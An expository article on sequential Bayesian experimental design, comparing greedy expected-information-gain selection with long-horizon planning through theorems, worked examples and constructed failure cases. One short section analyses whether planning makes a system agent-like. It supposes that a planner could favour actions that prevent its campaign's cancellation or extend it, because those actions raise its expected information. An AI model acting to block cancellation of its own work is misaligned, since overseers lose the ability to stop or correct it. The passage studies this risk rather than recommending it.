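# One-Step and Long-Horizon Planning in Sequential Experimental Design

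## What one-step and campaign-level experiment selection optimise

Sequential experimental design is the study of how to choose experiments one after another, using each result to inform the next choice. A doctor who orders a blood test and reads the result before deciding on a scan is doing this informally. The mathematical version dates to 1956, when the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed choosing the experiment expected to give the most information. For decades this calculation was too slow for most live experiments, but that has begun to change. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova et al., 2021) trains a neural network that picks the next experiment in milliseconds. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon et al., 2026) trains a language model to ask informative questions in the guessing game Twenty Questions, then tests it on a benchmark of clinical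 dialogues.

Software that chooses experiments can optimise one of two main objectives. It can pick each experiment for what it will reveal immediately, or it can plan a campaign, which is a sequence of experiments aimed at answering one question. When planning a campaign, it may accept a poor experiment now because it leads to better ones later. Both objectives use the same measure of information.

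### What a single experiment is worth

Suppose an experimenter wants to learn some unknown quantity θ, such as which disease a patient has or where a pipe is leaking. Before any experiment, a *prior* gives each possible value of θ a probability. The *design* d is the part of the experiment the experimenter can choose, such as which test to order or where to put a sensor, and the *outcome* y is the result. A *likelihood*, p(y | θ, d), gives the probability of each outcome for each value of θ under each design. After observing y, the experimenter uses Bayes' rule to multiply the prior by the likelihood and rescale the product so that the probabilities sum to one. This gives the *posterior*, which serves as the prior for the next experiment.

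*Entropy* puts a number on the uncertainty in such a distribution. For possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit; with natural logarithms it is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, eight equally likely suspects have 3 bits, and a certainty has none. The *expected information gain* (EIG) of a design is the fall in entropy that the experimenter should expect from using it:

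EIG(d) = H(prior) − E[H(posterior)]

where E stands for the average over the outcomes that the model predicts. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, note that the same number is the *mutual information* between θ and y, which gives a second way to compute it: take the uncertainty about the outcome, and subtract the uncertainty that someone who already knew θ would still have about it. The second form makes it plain why an unpredictable experiment need not be an informative one. Kriz and colleagues mention the question "Is it cute?", whose answer can vary even when the object is known. That part of the uncertainty is noise, and the subtraction removes it.

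Suppose a patient has a disease with probability 1/2, and a yes/no test is right 90% of the time whether or not the disease is present. The entropy before the test is 1 bit. A positive result moves the probability of disease to 0.9 and a negative result moves it to 0.1, and both leave 0.469 bits of entropy. The expected information gain (EIG) is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, or 0.368 nats. Calculating the EIG from the entropy of the test outcome gives the same answer, because the two outcomes are equally likely (1 bit) and 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the outcome would remain even if the patient's state were known.

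EIG is an average over possible outcomes, and a single outcome can increase the entropy. If a second run of the test contradicts the first, for example, the probability returns to 0.5 and the entropy rises back to 1 bit. EIG is never negative, so by this measure a free experiment is never worse in expectation than no experiment.

EIG is a default objective, and other choices are reasonable. Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, defend it as a general-purpose objective for an experimenter without a more specific goal, but accept that someone who wants a single best estimate might prefer to minimise squared error. EIG also depends heavily on the model, which supplies both the imagined outcomes and their probabilities, so a design with a high EIG under a bad model can yield very little information in the laboratory.

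### Adding up a campaign

A *history* consists of all the designs used and outcomes observed so far. A *design policy* is a rule that maps every possible history to the next design. It is much larger than a list of experiments because it has to cover results that may never occur. The *horizon* is the number of future experiments the experimenter takes into account when making the present choice.

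*Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) compares the main ways of running a campaign by whether they use feedback and whether they look ahead. In *batch design*, the experimenter chooses every design before seeing any outcome. They can choose experiments that complement one another, but can't adapt them to results. In *one-step selection*, also called greedy or myopic selection, the experimenter runs the design with the highest EIG under the current posterior, updates the posterior and repeats, without considering later experiments. *Campaign-level planning* uses feedback and looks ahead by choosing the design policy with the highest total EIG. Batch design and one-step selection are also policies, although batch design ignores outcomes, so the best policy does at least as well as either of them in expectation if the model is right.

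Using earlier results to choose later experiments sometimes has no benefit. *BINOCULARS for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2019) describes a standard case in which the aim is to learn about an unknown function under a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) with fixed settings. The information gained does not depend on the values observed, so the best batch is as good as the best adaptive policy.

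The total for a campaign has a simple relation to the one-step gains. Theorem 1 of Foster and colleagues states that the total EIG of a policy π over T experiments is the sum of the expected one-step gains along the way:

Total EIG(π) = E[EIG(d₁) + EIG(d₂ | h₁) + … + EIG(d_T | h_T₋₁)]

where hₜ is the history after t experiments and the average runs over the histories that the policy produces. The reason is bookkeeping. Each posterior is the next prior, so the entropy that remains after the first experiment is the entropy from which the second one starts. When one adds up the falls, everything in the middle cancels, and what remains is the entropy at the start minus the expected entropy at the end.

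The disease test illustrates the cancellation. The first run has an EIG of 0.531 bits. The second run starts from a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, so its EIG is only 0.211 bits, assuming that the two runs err independently. The sum is 0.742 bits, which matches the average fall in entropy over both runs, from 1 bit to 0.258 bits. Rainforth and colleagues add that the equality requires the experimenter to update beliefs about every unknown in the model, not only θ. Cheng and Huan (2025) prove in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* that the equality also holds when the system itself decides when to stop.

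A rule that maximises each term need not maximise the sum, because the first design helps determine how large the later terms can be. It does so partly through belief, since some posteriors are easier to narrow further than others. The effect can also be physical. Huan and Marzouk allow the state of a campaign to include the position of a mobile sensor, for example, and a measurement taken in one place may put a better site out of reach for the next. In an extreme case, the first term does not help to choose the first design at all. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes (2026)* uses test environments in which the EIG of the first action is exactly zero, so a one-step rule chooses that action by tie-break.

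### The term that one-step selection drops

The dependence between present and later experiments can go into the score of a design directly. With k experiments left and history h, the score is

Scoreₖ(d | h) = EIG(d | h) + E[the best available Scoreₖ₋₁ after adding d and y to h]

and Score₀ is zero. The first term is the immediate EIG. The second is the *continuation value*: the information expected from all later experiments, given the history after the present one, if the system chooses each of those experiments as well as it can. Jiang and colleagues write the same recursion for any measure of usefulness, and mathematicians know it as a Bellman equation. In principle one solves it backwards. At the last experiment there is no continuation value, so one-step selection and planning agree; that gives the value of each history with one experiment left, from which one can work out the best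 choice with two left, and so on. The right design can therefore change with the number of experiments remaining even when the beliefs are identical, as Huan and colleagues observe.

One-step selection keeps the first term and drops the second, usually because the second takes too much computation. With ten possible designs and two possible outcomes, each experiment can go 20 ways, so there are 8,000 possible histories after three experiments and about ten trillion after ten. A common compromise is to count only the next few steps. Kriz and colleagues do this with a training reward that sums EIG over K steps and can discount the later ones. Setting K to 1 gives one-step selection.

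Papers use these terms differently. Huan and Marzouk use "one-step lookahead" for a rule that keeps an approximate continuation value, and they warn that it is not greedy design. Jiang and colleagues use "lookahead" for the number of steps counted, so their one-step lookahead is the greedy rule. Cheng and Huan's "continuation value" includes the reward from the next experiment, whereas the continuation term in the recursion above starts one experiment later.

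### Two cuts in a line

Foster and colleagues illustrate the difference with the example of placing two breakpoints on a line from 0 to 1 to make the segments as even as possible. A one-step rule puts the first breakpoint at 1/2. The best second breakpoint is then 1/4 or 3/4, which leaves segments of length 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A planner chooses 1/3 and 2/3, which gives three equal segments, even though 1/3 is a worse choice than 1/2 for a single breakpoint.

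The puzzle's score measures evenness, but we can easily restate the puzzle in terms of information. Suppose a pipe of length 1 has a leak that is equally likely to be anywhere along it, and a sensor reports which side of it the leak is on. Both reports arrive at the end, so the second placement cannot use the first report.

| First sensor | Immediate EIG | Best second sensor | EIG of second sensor | Total |
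|---|---|---|---|---|
| at 1/2 | 1 bit | at 1/4 or 3/4 | 0.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| at 1/3 | 0.918 bits | at 2/3 | 0.667 bits | 1.585 bits |

After a first sensor at 1/2, a second one at 1/4 helps only if the leak is in the left half, which happens half the time. After a first sensor at 1/3, the second splits the remaining two-thirds evenly, so it helps whenever the leak is there, which happens two times in three. The one-step rule places the first sensor at 1/2 because that yields 1 bit, compared with 0.918 bits at 1/3. The planner gets 0.082 bits less from the first sensor but 0.167 bits more from the second, for a net gain of 0.085 bits, or a little under 6%.

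If the first report instead arrives before the second sensor is placed, the one-step rule bisects the pipe and then bisects whichever half contains the leak, gaining 2 bits in total. No policy can do better, because a yes/no report carries at most 1 bit, so planning ahead gains nothing. The best batch gains only 1.585 bits. In this example, feedback gains far more information than lookahead, and whether lookahead helps at all depends on when the reports arrive.

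One-step rules can also go wrong when they use the result of each measurement to choose the next. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a problem related to the breakpoint puzzle, in which the task is to find the highest point of an unknown curve with two measurements. A popular one-step rule measures the midpoint and then the middle of the left half, but the peak lies on the right. This is a single illustrative curve, so it does not show how often such failures happen.

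### Two questions about the continuation value

In the pipe example, the dropped term is worth 0.085 bits under one arrangement and nothing under another, but neither figure is much help in estimating its value in a drug trial or a materials laboratory. That requires theorems about classes of problems, and simulations and trials of particular problems.

The other question is whether including the term makes a system more like an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks (2025)*, which proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI", treats agency as a matter of degree, depending on a system's intelligence, the range of actions open to it and how far it pursues goals. A narrower test is more useful for experiment selection. Here, a system is *agent-like* to the extent that it takes steps whose only value is their later use, and has reason to influence whether and how its campaign continues.

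Planning can produce the first of these almost by definition, since putting a sensor at 1/3 gives up 0.082 bits for a later benefit. Whether it can produce the second is less clear. The recursion fixes the number of remaining experiments and chooses only designs, so this kind of planner cannot lengthen its own campaign. But if an available action could add an experiment or prevent a cancellation, the continuation value would count the extra information in that action's favour. One-step selection has no term that would include this information.

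## Theorems on when one-step selection is nearly optimal

One-step selection ignores the continuation value, but several theorems bound how much it can lose by doing so. Under each theorem, if a problem meets a given condition, one-step selection obtains at least a stated share of the best policy's value, or needs at most a stated number of experiments.

### Diminishing returns

Suppose an engineer places sensors around a building and each sensor covers the floor near it. The tenth sensor usually adds less than the first, because other sensors already cover much of its area. A measure of value is *submodular* if adding an item to a small set always raises the value by at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. In 1978 Nemhauser and colleagues proved that if a measure is submodular and adding an item never lowers the value, picking k items greedily obtains at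 least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the value of the best k items.

That theorem covers sets chosen in advance. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extended it to policies that respond to results. Their condition, *adaptive submodularity*, requires that the expected benefit of an experiment not yet run never increase as results accumulate, whatever those results are and not just on average. The expected benefit must also never be negative.

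Under these two conditions, the one-step policy obtains at least 1 − 1/e (about 0.632) of the expected value of the best policy with the same number of experiments, even if that policy plans the whole campaign. Planning can therefore improve on one-step selection by at most about 58% (1/0.632 ≈ 1.58), which is still a large possible gain.

The proof compares the benefit of the next experiment with the benefit of running the entire best policy. Suppose the budget is k experiments and the one-step system has already run a few. Call the difference between the best policy's value and the system's value so far the gap. If the system now ran the best policy from its beginning, in addition to what it had already done, its expected value would be at least the best policy's value, because extra experiments don't hurt in expectation. This run would therefore close the whole gap in expectation, using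 at most k experiments. Because returns diminish, the run adds at most k times the expected benefit of the best single experiment available now. One-step selection picks that experiment, so its next step closes at least 1/k of the gap in expectation.

After k experiments, the remaining gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best policy's value. This bound is 25% for two experiments and 35% for ten, and it approaches 1/e, or 37%, as k grows.

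By the same argument, if the one-step system runs ℓ experiments and the best policy runs k, the guaranteed share is 1 − e^(−ℓ/k). This is 86% with twice as many experiments and 95% with three times as many. A laboratory can therefore make up for a lack of planning by running more experiments when they are cheap.

Golovin and Krause also give a bound that a system can compute during a campaign. Under their conditions, no policy can gain more from k further experiments than the sum of the k largest benefits currently available from single experiments. If that sum is small, planning ahead can add little.

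### Whether information gain meets the condition

Information gain is often submodular for sets chosen in advance. Krause and Guestrin (2005), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that it is submodular if the observations are independent given the unknown quantity θ, meaning that once θ is known, one result doesn't help predict another. This condition holds for thermometers with independent random errors, and for the two sensors on the leaking pipe when both report at the end. For two sensors, the theorem guarantees that one-step selection achieves at least 75% of the best possible total. On the pipe, it gets 1.5 of a possible 1.585 bits, or 95%.

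Krause and Guestrin also show how the property can fail. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and wants to know whether they match. Looking at one coin gives 0 bits of information about this, and then looking at the other gives 1 bit, so the second look is worth more than the first. The tosses are independent but become dependent once someone knows whether they match.

Krause and Guestrin prove that no algorithm with a practical (polynomial) running time can guarantee a constant share larger than 63% on every problem with this property, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A planner may still do much better on a particular problem.

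The adaptive condition is stricter, and EIG can fail it even when the observations are independent given θ. The 90% accurate disease test is an example. After one positive result, a second run has an EIG of 0.211 bits, but if that run is negative, a third has an EIG of 0.531 bits. Adaptive submodularity doesn't allow a test's expected benefit to rise after any outcome, even if the benefit averaged over outcomes falls from run to run, as it does here. The 63% theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to one-step selection by EIG, even in this simple case.

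*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) notes that, for yes/no tests without noise, one-step EIG is equivalent to *generalised binary search*, which tries to rule out as much probability as possible with each test. The probability ruled out is adaptive submodular, so the same sequence of choices has a 63% guarantee if we measure progress by that probability instead of by bits.

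A designer can also replace the objective. In *Submodular Surrogates for Value of Information*, Chen, Javdani and colleagues (2015) build a substitute that is adaptive submodular and aligned with the original objective, then optimise it greedily. They ran the method on a physical robot that locates objects by touch.

### When returns diminish only partly

Fujii and Sakaue (2019), in *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity*, measure how far a problem is from meeting the condition. For a given history and a policy for the next k experiments, they calculate what each experiment would be worth if run immediately and weight that value by the probability that the policy will run the experiment. They then divide the sum of these weighted values by the value of the whole policy. The *adaptive submodularity ratio* is the lowest result over all such policies and the histories under consideration. A low ratio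 means that some experiments are worth much more together than they appear to be one at a time.

With a ratio of γ, one-step selection obtains at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best policy's value. A ratio of 1 gives the 63%, a ratio of 0.5 gives 39%, and a ratio of 0.1 gives about 10%. In the matching-coins example, each look is worth nothing by itself, so the ratio and the guarantee are both zero.

Fujii and Sakaue apply their analysis to choosing adverts one at a time while observing which customers each one reaches. In their general model, the value is submodular when the adverts are all fixed in advance, but not when each choice can depend on earlier results. The adaptive submodularity ratio is at least (k + 1)/(2k) for k adverts, so with ten adverts one-step selection is guaranteed at least 42% of the expected value of the best adaptive policy. The ratio has to be worked out for each class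 of problem, so this bound can't be carried over to chemistry experiments, for example.

### The cost of reaching a target

Some campaigns aim to reach a target value in as few experiments as possible, instead of working within a fixed budget. The guarantees for this goal are weaker, and they should be treated with some care because one had to be corrected. Golovin and Krause originally claimed that the greedy policy's expected number of experiments was at most 1 + ln Q times the minimum, where Q is the target value and value is measured in whole units. Nan and Saligrama found a flaw in the proof in 2017, and Golovin and Krause changed the factor to (1 + ln Q)².

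Harris and Nagarajan (2024) then disproved the squared version in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*. With Q = 1, both formulas give a factor of 1, so the greedy policy would be optimal if either were correct. In their example with four items, it costs at least 15% more than the best policy, and in a larger example found by computer search, it costs at least 30% more. They report that a factor of 4(1 + ln Q) still holds. These results don't affect the 63% guarantee for a fixed number of experiments.

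### Noisy tests

Noise is hardest to handle when it is *persistent*, meaning that repeating a test doesn't average out the error. In *Sequential Information Maximization*, Chen, Hassani and colleagues (2015) prove that one-step selection by information gain obtains close to the maximum information in some problems with persistent noise. Their bound depends on *separability*, which is roughly how well the noisy outcomes still distinguish between the underlying answers. They also find cases in which separability is too low and one-step selection fails to pick informative tests, so the dependence is not just a weakness of the proof.

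This theorem is closer to laboratory practice than the noise-free results, but to use it, a laboratory would need to know the separability of its problem. *Greedy Approximation Algorithms for Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2021) makes its own separability assumption for a related problem and acknowledges that this separability could be arbitrarily small in real applications.

### Tests that split the possibilities roughly in half

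Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization*, consider whether a reasonably balanced test is always available, rather than whether returns diminish. The unknown, Y, has finitely many possible values, and each test gives a yes or no answer. In the noise-free version, Y determines every answer, and the full set of answers determines Y.

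The EIG of a noise-free yes/no test depends only on p, the current probability of a yes. It equals the *binary entropy* h(p), the entropy of two possibilities with probabilities p and 1 − p, which peaks at 1 bit when p is 1/2. One-step selection therefore picks the test whose yes-probability is closest to one half. Suppose that at every step until the system has identified Y, some available test has a yes-probability within d of one half. Then the average number of tests that one-step selection needs is at most

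H(Y) / h(1/2 + d)

where H(Y) is the entropy of Y at the start, in bits.

The proof is an accounting argument. There are H(Y) bits to learn in total, and every test before the end has an expected gain of at least h(1/2 + d) bits. The average number of tests multiplied by that minimum gain can't exceed the total, and dividing gives the bound. No strategy can average fewer than H(Y) tests, because a yes/no answer carries at most 1 bit. The factor 1/h(1/2 + d) is therefore also a limit on how many times more tests one-step selection needs than the best possible plan:

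- d = 0.17 gives 1/0.915, or about 1.09.
- d = 0.22 gives 1/0.855, or about 1.17.
- d = 0.4 gives 1/0.469, or about 2.13.

Even when the best available question has a 90% chance of a particular answer, one-step selection needs at most a little over twice the minimum number of questions.

The first two values of d come from real datasets, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues used to play Twenty Questions about birds and about animals. They compared the measured number of questions with their own bound and with older bounds by Loveland (1985) and Dasgupta (2004).

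| | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 200 | 50 |
| Available questions | 312 | 85 |
| d | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| H(Y), the minimum for any strategy | 7.64 | 5.64 |
| One-step selection, measured average | 7.70 | 5.73 |
| New bound | 8.93 | 6.17 |
| Loveland's bound | 17.44 | 12.69 |
| Dasgupta's bound | 161.86 | 88.31 |

The measured averages matter more here than the bounds. In the bird game, even a perfect planner could save at most 0.06 of the average 7.70 questions, or less than 1%. In the animal game, it could save at most 0.09 of 5.73, or under 2%. Both games have many questions of different kinds, though, and the researchers made the answers consistent by giving a whole bird species the majority label when its images had conflicting labels. With a poorer set of questions, the greedy strategy can do far worse than the best one, as it does in problems Loveland constructed.

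Chattopadhyay and colleagues also construct a family of problems that attains their bound, so a tighter bound would need to use more than d and H(Y). These problems allow only questions of the form "Is it this one?". When the list of possibilities is long, a planner restricted to those questions would need about as many as one-step selection does. The shortfall from H(Y) then comes from the available questions, and planning would do little to remove it.

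The version with noise assumes that each answer flips independently with probability q. One-step selection then needs an average of at most

H(Y) / (h(1/2 + d) − h(q))

tests, where d now refers to the probability of the answer the system sees, flips included. The subtraction removes noise, as it does in the EIG. With d = 0.17 and a 10% chance of a flip, the denominator is 0.915 − 0.469 = 0.446, so the bound is 2.24 × H(Y). Most of the increase from 1.09 would affect any strategy, because a yes/no test with 10% flips can't give more than 0.531 bits.

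The system in this version stops once one value of Y is probable enough, and the theorem covers confidence levels only up to a limit. For d = 0.17 and 10% flips, Chattopadhyay and colleagues' formula gives a limit of about 96%.

### Conditions in a real laboratory

These theorems bound the loss if their conditions hold, which is often hard to tell in advance. Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for finding d beforehand. For the birds and animals, they measured it by running the one-step strategy on every possible answer. A laboratory can't do this with an unknown it hasn't yet identified. They also note that real noise often depends on Y, and that errors in different tests are often related.

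One-step selection may still work well on a problem that fails the conditions. In *On Greedy Maximization of Entropy*, Sharma and colleagues (2015) note that greedy selection is usually almost optimal in practice, well above 63% of the best achievable value, and partly explain why for one family of Gaussian models. A low guarantee is therefore weak evidence that planning would help.

Calculating the EIG is another difficulty. Choosing k of n possible experiments takes on the order of n × k estimates of information gain, and *Nonlinear Bayesian optimal experimental design using logarithmic Sobolev inequalities* (2024) points out that these can be very hard to make outside Gaussian models. Golovin and Krause's theorem still gives a guarantee when errors lead to a somewhat worse choice of experiment. For example, if the chosen experiment always has at least half the benefit of the best one,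 the guaranteed share falls from 63% to 39%.

Their theorem also applies when the prior is somewhat inaccurate, at least for a measure of value that doesn't depend on the prior, such as the area that sensors cover. If the prior gives every possible state between 0.8 and 1.6 times its true probability, the guarantee is again 39%. The theorem gives no guarantee for a *misspecified model*, which does not contain the true process, because such a model in effect assigns the truth a probability of zero.

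Golovin and Krause's framework also assumes that choosing an experiment reveals a state of the world without changing it. An experiment breaks this assumption if it uses up a scarce sample or moves a sensor out of reach of a better site. The proof requires the best policy to remain available after every one-step choice, but such experiments may rule it out.

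## Constructed problems in which one-step selection fails

When a problem violates the conditions of those theorems, one-step selection can miss almost all the available information, even in a campaign of two experiments.

### An instrument that needs calibrating

Suppose a laboratory wants to learn a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It owns an instrument with eight settings. At the right setting the instrument reads the bit exactly, and at the other seven it shows a random 0 or 1. Each setting is equally likely to be the right one. The laboratory has time for two experiments, and it can choose among three kinds:

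- a reading from the instrument at a setting of its choice
- a calibration run, which reveals the right setting but nothing about the bit
- a crude test, which gives the correct bit 60% of the time, with independent errors

The crude test has an EIG of 0.029 bits. A reading at a guessed setting is correct with probability 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 9/16, so its EIG is 0.011 bits. The calibration run has an EIG of exactly zero.

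| First experiment | Immediate EIG | Best second experiment | EIG of second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude test | 0.029 bits | Crude test | 0.028 bits | 0.057 bits |
| Guessed setting | 0.011 bits | Calibration | 0.114 bits | 0.125 bits |
| Calibration | 0 bits | Reading at the right setting | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Ranking the three possible first experiments by immediate expected information gain (EIG) reverses their true order. The one-step rule runs the crude test twice and gains 0.057 bits, while the planner calibrates first, then reads the bit, and gains more than 17 times as much.

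The one-step rule still fails in a longer campaign. After any number of crude tests, calibration has an EIG of zero, and another crude test has a higher EIG than using the instrument at a guessed setting. The rule therefore never calibrates or uses the instrument, and it needs about 37 crude tests on average to reach 95% confidence in the value of the bit.

The one-step rule would do better without the crude test. It would start with a guessed setting. Calibration would then have a positive EIG because it would show whether the guess was right, and the third experiment would read the bit exactly. An extra option can't hurt a planner with the right model, but here it makes the one-step rule lose nearly all the information it would have gained.

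In the leaking-pipe problem, feedback alone was enough. Here the laboratory needs both feedback and lookahead, because the best pair of experiments fixed in advance (calibration and one guessed setting) yields only 0.125 bits of information.

The guarantee for information gain does not apply here because it requires results to be independent once the bit is known. Calibration and the instrument's reading remain dependent, since someone who knows the bit and sees a wrong reading can rule out that setting. Chen, Hassani and Krause study this kind of dependence in *Near-optimal Bayesian active learning with correlated and noisy tests* and warn that greedily reducing uncertainty about the target often performs poorly. One-step selection can also gain an arbitrarily small fraction of what the planner gains. With 100 settings and a crude test that is right 51% of the time, one-step selection gains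 about 0.0006 bits from two experiments, while the planner still gains the full bit.

Calibrating first carries a risk that the one-step rule avoids. Calibration gives no information about the bit, so the planner's whole return depends on the second experiment taking place. In this example, calibrating is still the better choice as long as the second experiment has more than about a 3% chance of going ahead. Huan and colleagues credit greedy design with suiting campaigns of unknown length.

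### Counting the setting as something to learn

The one-step rule no longer fails if the laboratory also counts the right setting as a quantity of interest. Calibration then has an EIG of 3 bits, because it identifies which of eight equally likely settings is right. Reading the bit at a guessed setting has an EIG of 0.125 bits, and the crude test still has 0.029. The rule therefore selects calibration first, then reading the bit at the right setting.

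The drawback is that the rule now rewards information about settings for its own sake. Suppose the laboratory also owns an instrument with 64 settings that can't measure the hidden bit. Calibrating it yields 6 bits, so the one-step rule does that first, then calibrates the useful instrument for 3 bits. After two experiments, the laboratory has 9 bits about settings and none about the hidden bit, which is worse than running the crude test twice. To prevent this, someone has to list only the unknowns that will matter later, which is itself a form of planning.

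*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* studies the general problem in which many detailed hypotheses fall into a few classes and only the class matters. Greedily maximising information gain about the class performs poorly on this problem, and so does generalised binary search over the detailed hypotheses.

The paper's alternative, *EC²*, is still a one-step rule but uses a different score. It links every pair of hypotheses from different classes and weights each link by the product of their probabilities. A result cuts a link if it rules out either hypothesis, and the rule picks the test expected to cut the most weight. In the calibration example, the classes are the two values of the bit. Calibration cuts 98% of the weight and the crude test 76%, so the rule calibrates first. It would still calibrate the useless 64-setting instrument before the useful one, because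 doing so cuts more than 99.9%. EC² has a guarantee on its expected cost, but the guarantee weakens as the least likely hypothesis becomes less probable, and irrelevant details make individual hypotheses less probable.

### Environments where the first action reveals nothing

In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Kabir Murjani and Nisarg Patel test one-step selection on problems that all need a preparatory step. A system has two candidate models of an environment whose behavior may depend on earlier events, and it must choose a sequence of actions that can distinguish the models. In all four of their environments, every possible first action has an expected information gain (EIG) of exactly zero.

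In the *T-maze*, under one model, the environment stores its first signal and reveals it when the system runs down the corridor. Under the other model, the result is a coin flip every time. Running first is uninformative because no signal has been stored yet, but any first action followed by a run can distinguish the models. In the *cheat bandit*, a set of slot-machine arms, playing arm 1 and then arm 2 unlocks the best payout, but neither arm reveals anything by itself.

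Murjani and Patel compared greedy selection with a search over all sequences of the required length. They scored each method by its probability of producing a history to which the two models assign different probabilities. Greedy selection broke ties by taking the first action on its list, so they ran it with the list in both orders.

| Environment | Actions needed | Greedy, listed order | Greedy, reversed order | Exhaustive search |
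|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotating bandit | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Cheat bandit | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rotating maze | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Exhaustive search succeeds in all four environments. Greedy selection succeeds in two, and in one of those, the rotating maze, only when the actions happen to be listed in the right order.

Planning only part of the way to an informative action may be no better than not planning at all. In another set of problems, the informative action lies at the end of a corridor of adjustable length. A search that looked ahead exactly the length of the corridor found the action every time, but a search even one step shorter found nothing. The computation needed for exhaustive search grows exponentially with the number of steps, though Murjani and Patel's algorithm can quickly compute how far ahead the search must look.

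Random exploration takes less computation than planning and works about as well when the preparation is short. In the four environments, experiments designed by Murjani and Patel's method did no better than choosing actions uniformly at random, and in three of them the design was a uniformly random policy. In the corridors, the chance of finding the right sequence at random roughly halves with each extra step. With five attempts, the designed experiment gathered about twice as much evidence as random exploration at length two, and 50 times as much at length eight, where evidence is measured as the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true model. All these environments are synthetic, and the method requires both candidate models to be specified in advance.

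### Experiments that change what can be done next

One-step selection can also fail when every experiment is informative, if running one rules out another. Suppose a laboratory has a single sample and wants to know whether it has some property, starting from even odds. An assay is right 90% of the time but destroys the sample. A scan is right 80% of the time and leaves the sample intact. One-step selection picks the assay, which gains 0.531 bits and leaves no sample for a second test. A long-horizon planner picks the scan first, which gains 0.278 bits, and then the assay, which gains another 0.358. The total is 0.636 bits, about 20% more. If the assay left the sample intact, both methods would run it twice and gain 0.742 bits.

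A mobile sensor can cause the same kind of loss if it moves out of reach of a better site. Greedy design ignores such changes in the state of the campaign. *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2021) shows that ignoring them lets one solve for each greedy choice separately.

Huan and Marzouk note that greedy design does not account for a reward that comes only at the end of a campaign. A one-step system meant to learn therefore needs a reward for information after each experiment.

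### Measurements that spread themselves too thin

*Greedy Adaptive Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models* (Liu, Chong and Scharf, 2012) gives two examples in which the unknowns and the noise are Gaussian and each measurement is a weighted sum of the unknowns plus noise. Feedback has no value in these examples, as with the Gaussian process described earlier, so any shortfall of one-step selection comes from its lack of lookahead.

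The first example has two independent unknowns, each with a prior variance of 16, and noise with a variance of 1. In each of two rounds, the system can measure either unknown at full strength or both at half strength. In the first round, measuring both yields 2.32 bits and measuring one yields 2.04, so the one-step rule measures both. Its best second measurement adds 1.04 bits, for a total of 3.36. Measuring each unknown once at full strength yields 4.09 bits, or 22% more.

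Liu and colleagues then let the prior variance grow and adjust the weaker measurement to match. The final region of uncertainty under one-step selection grows without limit relative to the planner's, which they describe as arbitrarily worse performance. By the same formulas, one-step selection's share of the best total in bits falls towards 75%, the minimum that the diminishing-returns theorem guarantees for two experiments. The loss counts as modest if the laboratory cares about bits, but disastrous if it cares about the size of the remaining region.

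In the second example, the two unknowns are correlated and the system can measure any weighted combination of them, within a limit on the total strength. One-step selection measures a multiple of their sum and then a multiple of their difference, gaining 1.29 + 0.50 = 1.79 bits. The best plan measures mostly one unknown and then mostly the other, gaining 1.13 + 0.71 = 1.84 bits, an improvement of under 3%. Liu and colleagues also prove that one-step selection would be optimal if the system could measure only the sum and the difference.

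### Restricted questions and blurred answers

In noise-free yes/no problems, how well one-step selection performs depends on which questions are available. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that when every possible question about Y is available, one-step selection needs at most H(Y) + 1 questions on average, which is within one question of the minimum. They also describe Loveland's 1985 construction of problems with a restricted list of questions, in which one-step selection needs at least |Y|/16 times as many questions as the best strategy, where |Y| is the number of possible answers. With 1,000 possible answers, it needs at least 62.5 times as many.

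A loss this large has to build up over many poor choices. Asking one question never removes another from the list, so the system could switch to the best strategy at any point, whereas a laboratory that has destroyed its only sample could not.

Noise adds a separate cause of failure, the low separability that Chen and colleagues identified in *Sequential Information Maximization*. If errors are independent from run to run, a laboratory can repeat each test until it is confident of the true answer, then treat the problem as noise-free, with more runs per test. Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider this unrealistic for most applications because repeatable tests are rare.

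### How common the failures are

A constructed problem proves that one-step selection can fail, but its designer chose the numbers to make it fail. In the family that contains Liu and colleagues' first example, one-step selection is optimal when the prior variance is about 2.9. If the instrument in the calibration example had four settings instead of eight, guessing a setting would beat the crude test, and the one-step rule would guess, calibrate and read the bit only one experiment later than the planner.

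One-step selection performed much better in the bird-guessing game than Loveland's construction would suggest, although both have 200 possible answers and a restricted list of questions. It came within 1% of the minimum in the game, whereas the construction allows a factor of 12.5. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of broad and narrow questions in real lists, and they cite similar evidence from a system that labels street scenes. But in all of these systems the object is fixed and the questions are ready to use, so their success is weak evidence that one-step selection would work in laboratories where instruments need preparation or samples run out.

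*Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020), which is closer to laboratory practice, describes many learning problems as particularly well suited to looking only one step ahead. This is a judgement about problem types rather than a count of them.

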